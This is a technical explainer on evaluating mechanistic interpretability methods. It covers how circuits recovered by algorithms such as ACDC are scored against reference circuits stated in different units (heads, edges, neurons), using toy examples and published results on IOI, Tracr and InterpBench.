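# Scoring recovered circuits against reference circuits drawn at a different level of detail

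## Circuits, their units, and where reference circuits come from

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what procedure the network follows to produce its outputs. Their work often produces a circuit, which is a claim that certain parts of the network, connected in a certain way, perform a certain task. People have found circuits by hand, and many algorithms now search for them automatically. To test such an algorithm, researchers run it on a network whose circuit they already know, or think they know. The circuit they take as the right answer is the reference circuit, and the one the algorithm returns is the recovered circuit.

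A recovered circuit and its reference circuit often consist of different kinds of units, so they can't be compared item by item. The reference may consist of large blocks of the network, while the algorithm returns single neurons or directions that another algorithm learned. A circuit's resolution is the kind of unit used to describe it, and a score means little until the two resolutions match.

### A transformer as a graph

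Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers at each token position. That vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer $i$ as

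$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its MLP block. Because layers only add, a late layer can read directly what a much earlier one wrote.

An attention block consists of several parallel attention heads. A head moves information between positions. Some of its weights determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and the rest determine what it copies from them into the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It maps the stream into a wider hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back. Heads and MLP blocks are the components, the usual coarse units of circuit work. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 language model used in much of the circuit literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

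A model can be drawn as a directed graph, with a node for every component and an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. The graph is dense because every component writes to the same stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes edges as abstract objects that represent information flow between two nodes. They are not physical connections with their own weights. Some researchers divide them further, with separate edges into a head's queries and keys (which determine where it attends) and into its values (which determine what it copies).

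### Neurons, subspaces and dictionary features

The most obvious unit smaller than a component is the neuron, which is one coordinate of a component's activation vector. An MLP block has both a hidden vector and an output vector, so its neurons can be coordinates of either. Arora and colleagues looked for subject-verb agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, and found circuits about 100 times smaller among hidden coordinates than among output coordinates. When they ranked neurons with a better method, about 200 hidden ones reproduced the model's behaviour on the task almost completely. They suspect that the difference in size comes from the nonlinear function, which acts on each hidden coordinate separately and so gives each a separate role.

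However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to units that they have to learn. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary with far more entries than the vector has coordinates. Each entry is called a dictionary feature, and researchers hope it stands for one concept. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) point out in *Sparse Transformer* that in an ordinary model nobody can check whether such features are units the model computes with or artefacts of the decomposition.

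A subspace is a set of directions in activation space, which need not line up with single neurons. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) splits the whole space into subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible. It tests these subspaces against variables in known GPT-2 Small circuits and proposes using subspaces as nodes in future circuits.

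These units differ in kind as well as size. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, the places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Matching a circuit of heads to a circuit of features therefore means matching places to variables, and one place can hold several variables.

### Ablation and faithfulness

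The basic experiment on a circuit is ablation, which replaces an activation with something that lacks its information to see how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, probably because later parts of the network rely on the average value as a kind of constant, so they used averages instead. An interchange intervention also uses a value from another input, but the researcher predicts beforehand how the output should change if the part has its claimed role in the circuit.

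Ablating everything outside a circuit gives its faithfulness, the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. Mueller and colleagues use the form

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is some measure of performance, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 that it does no better than nothing. The measure is often a logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a wrong one.

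Faithfulness is attractive because researchers can compute it on any model without knowing the true circuit, but a faithful circuit can still be missing parts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either one works. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful but is only half of the true circuit. They therefore also ask for circuits to be complete and minimal. A complete circuit keeps behaving like the full model when the same parts are removed from both, and a minimal circuit contains no unnecessary parts. Both properties are hard to establish by experiment because the number of subsets to try grows exponentially, so it helps to have a known correct circuit for comparison.

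### Human analyses: the indirect object circuit

Some reference circuits come from published analysis by people. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four of these, covering tasks from completing Python documentation to predicting the letters of an acronym. The best known is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification (IOI).

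The task is to finish a sentence that introduces two people and then repeats one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", and the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3 percent of such sentences. The task can be solved by listing the names, removing the repeated one and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. At each step they looked for heads whose influence on the parts already found made a large difference, then studied where those heads attend and what they write. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

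| Group | Where it attends in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | from the token after the first "John" back to "John" | copy information about "John" onto the next token |
| Duplicate token heads | from the second "John" to the first | signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | from the second "John" to the token after the first | produce the same signal by another route |
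| S-inhibition heads | from the last token to the second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | from the last token to "Mary" | copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | from the last token to the names | push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | varies from head to head | take over if the name movers stop working |

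The evidence for the roles is uneven, but it is strong for the three name movers. When Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. For the duplicate token and induction heads, they list checks that they did not have time to run.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Even this detailed account can't show one signal without the other, because it represents each head as a single node.

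The IOI circuit also has known errors as a reference. It reaches 87 percent of the full model's logit difference, but it is incomplete. A greedy search for damaging ablations found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks. In early tests, Wang and colleagues knocked these out one at a time and found that the model still did the task well without any single one except the first, but they left closer study to future work. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) later replaced the value of each part of GPT-2 Small with its value from a different sentence, over 10,000 IOI samples, and counted how often the answer changed. Some heads outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP block changed the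 answer 99.9 percent of the time, yet an algorithm that returns this block loses points because the usual reference leaves it out.

### Compiled programs: Tracr

The alternative is to build the circuit into the model. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs written in RASP, a small language, into transformer weights. An elementwise operation in RASP changes the value at each position separately, much like an MLP block, and a select-aggregate operation gathers values from chosen positions, much like a head.

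Tracr first traces the program into a graph with one node per operation and lists the values each variable could take. It translates each operation into an MLP or attention block, then assigns the blocks to layers so that nothing runs before its inputs are ready. Next it gives each variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream, and finally it fills in the weight matrices. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the running fraction.

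A Tracr reference is therefore exact down to single directions, but Tracr models are very different from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues note that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero and that no two variables share a direction. A discovery algorithm could do well on such a model for reasons that don't apply to a trained one.

### Circuits by training: InterpBench

InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, is a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to implement a known circuit. 85 of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified IOI circuit. The training method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), uses two models. The high-level model already implements the circuit, and for most of the collection it is the Tracr transformer. The low-level model is an ordinary transformer with more heads than the circuit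 requires. A fixed map assigns each high-level component to a part of the low-level model and leaves some low-level components unassigned.

Training then goes through pairs of inputs, a base and a source, and makes three corrections to the low-level model's weights for each pair.

1. Choose a component of the high-level model at random. Run both models on the base input, but set the chosen component, and the part assigned to it in the low-level model, to the value it takes on the source input. Penalise any difference between the two outputs.
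2. Choose an unassigned component of the low-level model. Run that model on the base input with the component set to its value on the source input. Penalise any departure from the correct answer to the base input.
3. Run the low-level model on the base input with no intervention, and penalise wrong answers.

Suppose the component in step 1 computes which name occurs twice. On the base sentence its value is "John", and the high-level model outputs "Mary". Replacing that value with a source value that means "Mary occurs twice" changes the high-level model's output to "John". The low-level model's output has to change in the same way, which can happen reliably only if the assigned part carries that information.

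Step 2 is the "strict" part, which earlier interchange intervention training lacked. Gupta and colleagues show why it is needed using the example of a model that should compute $3x + 2$ with one of its three nodes. Without step 2, the model can get every answer right and respond correctly to interventions on the assigned node while the two spare nodes do part of the computation. In practice, they found that models trained without the strictness penalty had components outside the circuit that affected the output, while the SIIT models had almost none.

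The main models were trained until they passed both intervention tests on every validation example, but this guarantee depends on the kind of intervention. Replacing components outside the circuit with their means did almost no harm, while replacing them with zeros sometimes did a lot. In one model, zeroing the median outside component changed 75 percent of the answers. An outside component may still supply a constant that the rest of the model needs, since SIIT penalises it only for varying. Gupta and colleagues allow that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that zero ablation has a poor reputation.

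Two later papers extend the collection. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds labels for what each component does, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight new models with edges split by query, key and value. The second extension started from 30 candidate programs, but 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, so the recipe is not yet automatic.

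### Every reference has a resolution

InterpBench's map assigns heads to heads and MLP blocks to MLP blocks. Step 1 always swaps a head's whole output, so training fixes the head's total contribution but not how the computation is distributed inside it. One neuron might do all of it, or all the neurons might share it. The reference is therefore accurate for heads but doesn't specify what individual neurons do, even though the Tracr program behind it was exact down to single directions.

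The IOI model in the collection has an even coarser reference, a simplified circuit with three nodes: a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover head. The low-level model has six layers of four heads each, and each node maps to an entire layer. If an algorithm returns only one of the four heads in an assigned layer, this reference can't be used to check whether it is the right one.

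Human references vary just as much. Geng and colleagues list their IOI reference as 963 edges, while the analysis it comes from describes 26 heads. Their docstring reference has 24 edges, and their acronym reference is a list of eight heads with no edges.

Gupta and colleagues named training at finer resolution, with subspaces in place of heads, as future work. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a collection of SIIT models trained that way. The closest work is *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025), which fine-tunes GPT-2 Large so that a linear projection of its residual stream matches the residual stream of a compiled Tracr model. During training, the method also replaces everything outside that subspace with values from other examples, which resembles the strictness penalty. The resulting models scored between 95.0 and 99.9 percent on three tasks, and noise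 in the chosen subspace hurt performance far more than noise in random directions. But the training never changes one program variable and checks that the output changes as it would in the program. Vergara-Browne and Soto also say that the model seems to stop representing the variables on inputs far from its training data, and they leave the benchmarking of interpretability methods to later work.

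Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer model, the Sparse Transformer, on children's stories. It lets only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block fire at a time, which forces each neuron to specialise. Its units are therefore known at neuron resolution, but its circuits are not, because Korznikov and colleagues found them by ablation and search. Those circuits have a median of 12 neurons per prediction. So there are models with known circuits at head resolution and a model with known units at neuron resolution, but no established benchmark has both.

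### A small example

A toy network can show what goes wrong when the recovered and reference circuits are drawn at different levels of detail. It has an input I, an output O and four heads, with A and B in layer 1 and C and D in layer 2. Each head has 10 neurons, for a total of 40. To keep the counting simple, the network has no MLP blocks and no direct edge from I to O. It has 12 edges: four from I to the heads, four from A and B to C and D, and four from the heads to O.

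The task is a simplified version of IOI. Head A detects the repeated name, head C copies the other name, and heads B and D are not involved. Two methods have been applied to the network.

| Circuit | Unit | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | edges between heads | I→A, A→C, C→O |
| Method 1 | heads | A and C |
| Method 2 | neurons | 6 of A, 3 of C, 1 of B |

The standard scores against a reference are precision, the share of what a method returned that belongs to the reference, and recall, the share of the reference that the method returned. A method that returned the three reference edges plus B→C would have a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1. Many methods give every edge a score and leave the cut-off to the user. For those, researchers report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen edge in the reference outscores a randomly chosen edge outside it. An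 AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Neither method in the table returned edges. Method 1 returned exactly the heads on the reference path, but not how they connect. Nine of Method 2's ten neurons lie in A or C. Neither circuit includes a rule for deciding whether the tenth counts as wrongly identifying head B, or whether three neurons out of ten count as finding C.

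## Converting between lists of components and lists of connections

In the toy network, Method 1 returned heads A and C, while the reference consists of three edges. The easiest way to compare them is to reduce the reference to the heads its edges connect. These are also A and C, so Method 1 has a precision and a recall of 1. But this comparison ignores the wiring, which is most of the information in an edge reference. A benchmark that ranks methods by edges also needs an edge list from every method, so someone has to decide which edges a list of heads implies.

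### Two conversion rules

The *outgoing rule* keeps every edge that leaves a kept node. The *internal rule* keeps an edge only if it connects two kept nodes. Both rules treat the input and the output as kept nodes. For Method 1's two heads, the two rules give the following:

| Comparison | Correct edges | Extra edges | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads only | none needed | none | 1 | 1 |
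| Internal rule | I→A, A→C, C→O | I→C, A→O | 3/5 | 1 |
| Outgoing rule | I→A, A→C, C→O | I→C, A→O, I→B, I→D, A→D | 3/8 | 1 |

Method 1 returned the same two heads in every row. Its scores also depend on how the conversion rule treats the input. If the outgoing rule counted only the edges leaving A and C, it would leave out I→A, and Method 1 would have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 2/3.

The loss of precision grows with the circuit. Every node can connect to every later one, so the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, as *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out. Suppose the reference is a chain of $k$ heads, one per layer, and a method returns exactly those heads. The chain has $k+1$ edges. The internal rule produces $k(k-1)/2$ edges between heads, $k$ from the input and $k$ to the output, so

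$$\text{precision} = \frac{k+1}{k(k-1)/2 + 2k} = \frac{2(k+1)}{k(k+3)}.$$

With two heads this is 0.6, and with ten it is 0.17, although the list of heads is perfect in both cases.

Precision counts all extra edges equally, even though some have no effect on the circuit's output. To run an edge circuit, researchers compute the kept edges normally and feed replacement values into all the others. Three of the outgoing rule's extra edges lead into B or D. All the edges out of B and D carry replacement values, so what those heads receive can't affect the output. The five-edge and eight-edge circuits therefore give identical outputs on every input, despite their different precision.

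The other two extra edges are live under both rules. A→O lets A write straight to the output, and I→C lets C read the input without going through A. Method 1's result includes neither route, but the converted circuit can use both, so testing it does not quite test what the method found. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping all outgoing edges raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

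The outgoing rule is a natural choice because it keeps exactly the edges that a node ablation leaves intact. Ablating heads B and D whole replaces everything they send and leaves every edge out of I, A and C intact, which gives the eight-edge circuit. Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing edge for this reason when they converted InterpBench's node-based references, and in one case 30 listed edges became 587.

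### From connections back to components

The reverse conversion, from edges to nodes, usually counts a node as found if the circuit contains at least one of its edges. This requires no guesses, but it discards how the nodes are connected. Suppose a method returned I→A, A→O, I→C and C→O for the toy network. The circuit's heads are A and C, so it scores perfectly on nodes. But C receives nothing from A, so it lacks the information about which name to avoid. The circuit's edge precision is 1/2 and its edge recall is 2/3.

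To compare an edge-based method with node-based ones, *IBCircuit* (2026) instead scores each node by how much removing it affects the model. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off on edges. The resulting node ranking can also differ from one based on the edges the method kept, because removing a node disturbs all its outgoing edges at once.

### ACDC and its edge references

These choices shaped the first large comparison of automated methods, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that searches over edges. ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the value on the edge with its value from a corrupted input, such as an IOI sentence with three unrelated names.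 It then measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero when they are identical. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

To score ACDC, Conmy and colleagues needed edge lists for circuits published mainly as diagrams. For each arrow between groups of heads in the IOI diagram, they connected every head in one group to every head in the other, through the query input or through the key and value inputs, as the diagram indicated. They also added all connections between these heads and the MLP blocks, the input and the output. The MLP connections make sense because Wang and colleagues let a direct path between two heads pass through MLP blocks. With these connections in the reference circuit, an algorithm doesn't lose points for returning an edge from the first MLP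 block to a circuit head.

Conmy and colleagues' converted reference has 1,041 edges, about 3 percent of the 32,923 in their graph of GPT-2 Small. Geng and colleagues' version has 963. Some of that gap may arise because software packages differ in whether they count certain internal links as edges. But all-pairs conversion also adds edges that nobody tested individually. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their references probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

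Conmy and colleagues had to make further judgement calls for the Greater-Than circuit, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The published circuit includes all earlier connections to the queries of certain heads in the middle layers. Those connections would have made up more than half of the edge list, so they kept only the ones from early MLP blocks. They connected MLP blocks within a group to one another, but not heads within a group. This gave 262 edges. In one run ACDC returned 68 edges, which covered all five types of component. All 68 were in the earlier analysis, so precision was perfect, but recall against the 262 edges was only about a quarter. It is hard to tell how much of that shortfall comes from ACDC and how much from the way the reference was expanded.

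The Docstring circuit allows a direct comparison between a list of heads and a list of edges. It predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who analysed the circuit, tested a set of eight heads. They also suggested specific edges but had no software to test them. Conmy and colleagues ran both the set of heads and the suggested edges.

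| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Suggested edges only | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The 464-edge version is described as having all connections between the given heads. But eight heads form only 28 pairs, which allows at most 84 edges through queries, keys and values. Most of the 464 edges must therefore connect to other parts of the network, which fits the outgoing rule rather than the internal one. The choice of version also affects how well ACDC appears to perform, since its 34-edge circuit is almost as faithful as the suggested edges but clearly less faithful than the version with all connections.

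### Node-based methods on an edge scale

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods that select nodes. Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, balancing how closely the circuit matches the full model against the circuit's size. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and keeps the highest-scoring ones. For both methods, Conmy and colleagues used the internal rule, counting the edges between kept nodes.

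Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, object that such a conversion may make it impossible for SP and HISP to rank the edges correctly, because two nodes can both be important while the edge between them is not. An edge enters the converted circuit only when both its ends do, so in the toy network I→A and A→O always enter together, although only I→A is in the reference. Node scores that tie A and C at the top and put B and D below them have an AUROC of 1 on heads. On edges, they get 24/27, or 0.89, counting ties as half, which is the highest AUROC any node scores can reach.

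Conmy and colleagues also scored all three methods on nodes, a comparison they considered fairer to SP and HISP. The table gives some of the AUROC values for tests in which the replacement values came from corrupted inputs.

| Task and what the methods optimised | ACDC: edges / nodes | SP: edges / nodes | HISP: edges / nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring, KL divergence | 0.982 / 0.950 | 0.937 / 0.928 | 0.805 / 0.881 |
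| Greater-Than, KL divergence | 0.853 / 0.890 | 0.806 / 0.827 | 0.693 / 0.642 |
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.869 / 0.880 | 0.823 / 0.842 | 0.789 / 0.668 |
| Greater-Than, probability difference | 0.461 / 0.766 | 0.812 / 0.811 | 0.706 / 0.631 |
| IOI, logit difference | 0.589 / 0.777 | 0.707 / 0.797 | 0.836 / 0.728 |

They call the two sets of results broadly similar, which is fair for the first three rows, where ACDC leads on both scales, but not for the last. In the last row, HISP ranks first on edges and last on nodes, while ACDC ranks last on edges and nearly ties with SP for first on nodes. Scoring on nodes also did not always help the node-based methods, since HISP's score fell on both IOI and Greater-Than. The theoretical ceiling on converted edge scores is evidently only one of several differences between the two scales.

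### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues looked at a related mismatch, in which researchers specify a circuit as a set of edges but test it by ablating nodes. They identified six choices that together define an ablation test. The last column gives the choices behind the 87 percent faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
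|---|---|---|
| Resolution | layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, dictionary features | heads |
| What to ablate | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | nodes |
| Replacement value | zero, mean, value from another input, noise | mean |
| Token positions | all, or only those in the circuit | those in the circuit |
| Direction | damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | damage |
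| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside it |

Of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed, no two made the same six choices.

Like the conversion rules, the direction of an intervention (restoring or ablating) and the set of nodes or edges it changes can open routes outside the claimed circuit. One test runs the model on a corrupted input and restores the circuit's nodes to their normal values. Another runs it on a normal input and ablates every edge outside the circuit. Both check whether the circuit suffices for the task, but in the first, the restored signal can leave the circuit through any edge, while in the second it can travel only along the circuit's edges.

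### Retesting published circuits

It is not entirely clear whether the IOI circuit is a list of nodes or a list of edges. Its diagram shows which groups of heads feed which others, and Miller and colleagues read it as a list of edges. However, Wang and colleagues call the circuit an induced subgraph, which in graph theory means a set of nodes with all the edges between them, and they define its output by ablating the nodes outside it. Their test therefore left intact some connections that the diagram doesn't show, such as the direct one from the previous token heads to the name movers.

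When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the score rose to an average of close to 150 percent. This means that the circuit's logit difference in favour of the right name was much larger than the full model's. They find this concerning because, of all the tests they ran, this one best represents the original hypothesis. The result also shows that extra routes don't always raise a circuit's score. On balance, the routes that the node test left open lowered the logit difference, and closing them moved the circuit's behaviour further from the model's.

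Other choices mattered as well:

- Values from individual three-name sentences gave lower scores than averages over such sentences. The difference was statistically significant for node ablation but not for edge ablation.
- Scores were consistently lower when the test ignored the circuit's token positions.
- Computing the averages from more sentences raised the score, and sentences in which the second clause begins with the first-named person scored higher than the rest.

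Even the order of averaging and division had a large effect on the scores. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then took the ratio of circuit to model. Taking the ratio for each sentence first gave substantially higher scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 100 percent, but the ratios for the two sentences are 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences, where the ratios varied widely and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

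The Docstring circuit has the same mismatch. Its analysts specified edges and token positions but tested whole heads at all positions, ablating with values from other inputs. In that test the circuit chose the right variable name 58 percent of the time, against 56 percent for the full model. Miller and colleagues found that ablating edges instead of whole heads made the circuit look considerably worse when they used values from other inputs, and better when they used mean values. Restricting the test to the specified positions also had a large effect, generally lowering the scores. They conclude that the heads contribute significantly at positions the circuit leaves out.

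The third circuit recalls which sport a famous athlete plays, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Miller and colleagues tested this Sports Players circuit only with edge ablation, so their results don't compare node and edge ablation here, but the choice of replacement values mattered a lot. With values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy among the three possible sports fell to zero. Part of the reason is that these values push the model towards a wrong sport. Ablating the whole model with mean values gives chance accuracy, about 33 percent, while ablating it with values from the other prompt gives zero. The original researchers wanted to locate the recall of facts rather than find a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute them.

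### The reference depends on the ablation too

Miller and colleagues then examined two Tracr models. One computes the running fraction of tokens that are "x", and Conmy and colleagues' reference for it includes an edge from the input to an attention head in the second layer. This edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge is therefore necessary under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but unnecessary under ablation that replaces its value with one from another input, which changes nothing.

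The reference contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but all three algorithms had used values from other inputs for ablation. ACDC's edge AUROC was 0.679 on this model and 0.200 on the other, which reverses lists. With zero ablation, it scored 1.000 on both. Miller and colleagues instead redefined the references as the edges needed when values come from other inputs, and changed SP and HISP to ablate edges. All three algorithms then recovered both circuits perfectly. The earlier low scores came largely from mismatched tests rather than poor search.

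Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a correct circuit until someone also specifies the ablation. A precise question often settles which ablation to use. For example, zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one that takes the output of a name as given and only has to select the right name.

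### When each rule is fair

If a method claims only a set of heads, the fairest main score is on heads. When an edge score is unavoidable, the internal rule is reasonable because it doesn't penalise the method for edges that lead nowhere. But it will score long lists of correct heads too low, so the node score should appear beside it.

The outgoing rule is a fair way to run a circuit that was defined or validated by node ablation, as InterpBench's references were. It is a poor basis for computing precision unless the reference is converted the same way. In the toy network, converting both circuits with either rule brings Method 1's precision back to 1, but only because the comparison no longer tests how the components are connected.

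Neither rule is a fair test of a circuit whose authors claim particular edges. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for such circuits, at specific token positions if the circuit specifies them. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) calls for reporting the circuit's size and the ablation rule, both of which depend on the conversion if the circuit has been converted.

Sometimes conversion is unnecessary because the method can work in the other unit. Miller and colleagues rewrote SP and HISP to select edges, and Gupta and colleagues tested separate node and edge versions of SP on InterpBench. Such a rewrite takes more work and computing time, but the method then determines directly whether each edge belongs in the circuit.

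## Projecting neurons and features onto heads, and heads onto neurons

Method 2 in the toy network returned ten neurons: six from head A, three from C and one from B. The reference path runs through A and C. Comparing the two requires a rule for how many of a head's neurons a method must return to get credit for that head. A rule that converts a circuit stated in one unit into one stated in another is a projection rule.

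### From neurons up to heads

Suppose head $h$ has $n_h$ neurons and the method returned $k_h$ of them. A projection rule gives the head a credit $c_h$ between 0 and 1. Three simple rules are:

- *Any unit:* $c_h = 1$ if $k_h \geq 1$, and 0 otherwise.
- *Threshold:* $c_h = 1$ if $k_h / n_h \geq \tau$, and 0 otherwise, for some chosen share $\tau$.
- *Proportional:* $c_h = k_h / n_h$.

If $R$ is the set of reference heads, then

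$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{h \in R} c_h}{\sum_{h} c_h}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{h \in R} c_h}{|R|}.$$

When every credit is 0 or 1, these are the usual definitions. For Method 2 they give:

| Rule | Credit for A, B, C | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unit | 1, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Threshold of one half | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Proportional | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 9/10 | 0.45 |

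The threshold matters as much as the choice of rule. At $\tau = 0.3$, A and C count and B doesn't, so Method 2 scores perfectly. Above 0.6, no head counts. Researchers have to choose the threshold before looking at the reference, because otherwise they could make the same ten neurons look perfect or worthless.

Under the any-unit rule, random guesses score well. If a method picked ten of the 40 neurons at random, each head would have a 96 percent chance of containing at least one. The picks would usually cover all four heads, giving a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, not far below Method 2's score. Under the proportional rule, random picks average a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/4, so Method 2 is easier to distinguish from chance.

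The any-unit rule also favours large components. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 neurons, while an MLP block has 3,072 hidden neurons. A method that returned one neuron in a thousand at random would hit a given head about 6 percent of the time and a given MLP block about 95 percent of the time. Any-unit scores therefore mean little unless they are compared with the score of a random selection of the same size.

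The proportional rule has the opposite fault. It gives a method full recall only if the method returns every neuron in every reference head, even though many of a component's neurons seem not to contribute to the task.

### How much of a component a circuit uses

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* describes a method that selects blocks, heads and neurons in a single training run. Each unit has a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 and passes on the mixture

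$$h = m\,h^{\text{clean}} + (1-m)\,h^{\text{corrupted}},$$

so a unit with $m = 0$ carries only its value from a corrupted prompt. Training adjusts about 55,000 masks in GPT-2 Small. It keeps the circuit's output close to the full model's and the right answer ahead of the wrong one, with a penalty for every open mask. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Switching off a head or block also switches off every neuron inside it.

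The resulting pruning rates indicate how many neurons the method discarded inside the components it kept. The pronoun task is to continue sentences like "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

| Task | Components kept | Neurons discarded in kept heads | Hidden neurons discarded in kept MLP blocks | Output neurons discarded in kept MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34 heads, 6 MLP blocks | 35% | 47% | 20% |
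| Gendered pronouns | 32 heads, 3 MLP blocks | 39% | 64% | 45% |
| Greater-Than | 9 heads, 6 MLP blocks | 23% | 82% | 67% |

Suppose a reference listed exactly the nine heads and six MLP blocks in the last row. The method would have found every component and nothing else, but its recall under the proportional rule, counting hidden neurons for the MLP blocks, would be only a little over one half. A threshold of one half would still count at least four of the six MLP blocks as missed, because the blocks keep 18 percent of their hidden neurons on average, so at most two of them can reach the threshold.

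These shares depend on the penalty, and a stronger one would discard more. On IOI, the pruned circuit was right 95.8 percent of the time, about as often as a circuit from Edge Pruning, an earlier method that works on connections between whole components. But its KL divergence from the full model was 0.466, compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning. The gap was similar on the pronoun task and almost zero on Greater-Than. So some of what the method discarded probably affected the model's other predictions, though the comparison can't separate the effect of discarding neurons from that of discarding whole blocks.

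### From heads down to neurons

The simplest way to project a reference downwards is to label every neuron in a reference head as correct. In the toy network, this gives 20 correct neurons. Method 2 returned nine of them and one other, for a precision of 9/10 and a recall of 9/20. The proportional rule gives the same scores, as it always does when all components are the same size. When sizes differ, the downward projection gives large components more weight, so one MLP block in GPT-2 Small counts as much as 48 heads.

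This labelling penalises a method that returns only the few neurons that carry out the task. Suppose three neurons in A and two in C carry out the whole task. A method that returns exactly those five has a recall of 1/4. A method that returns all 20 neurons in both heads has perfect precision and recall, although 15 of them contribute nothing to the task. The effect can be much larger in practice. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 hidden neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. If 100 such neurons all lay in one MLP block the size of those in GPT-2 Small, their recall against a label for the whole block would be about 3 percent.

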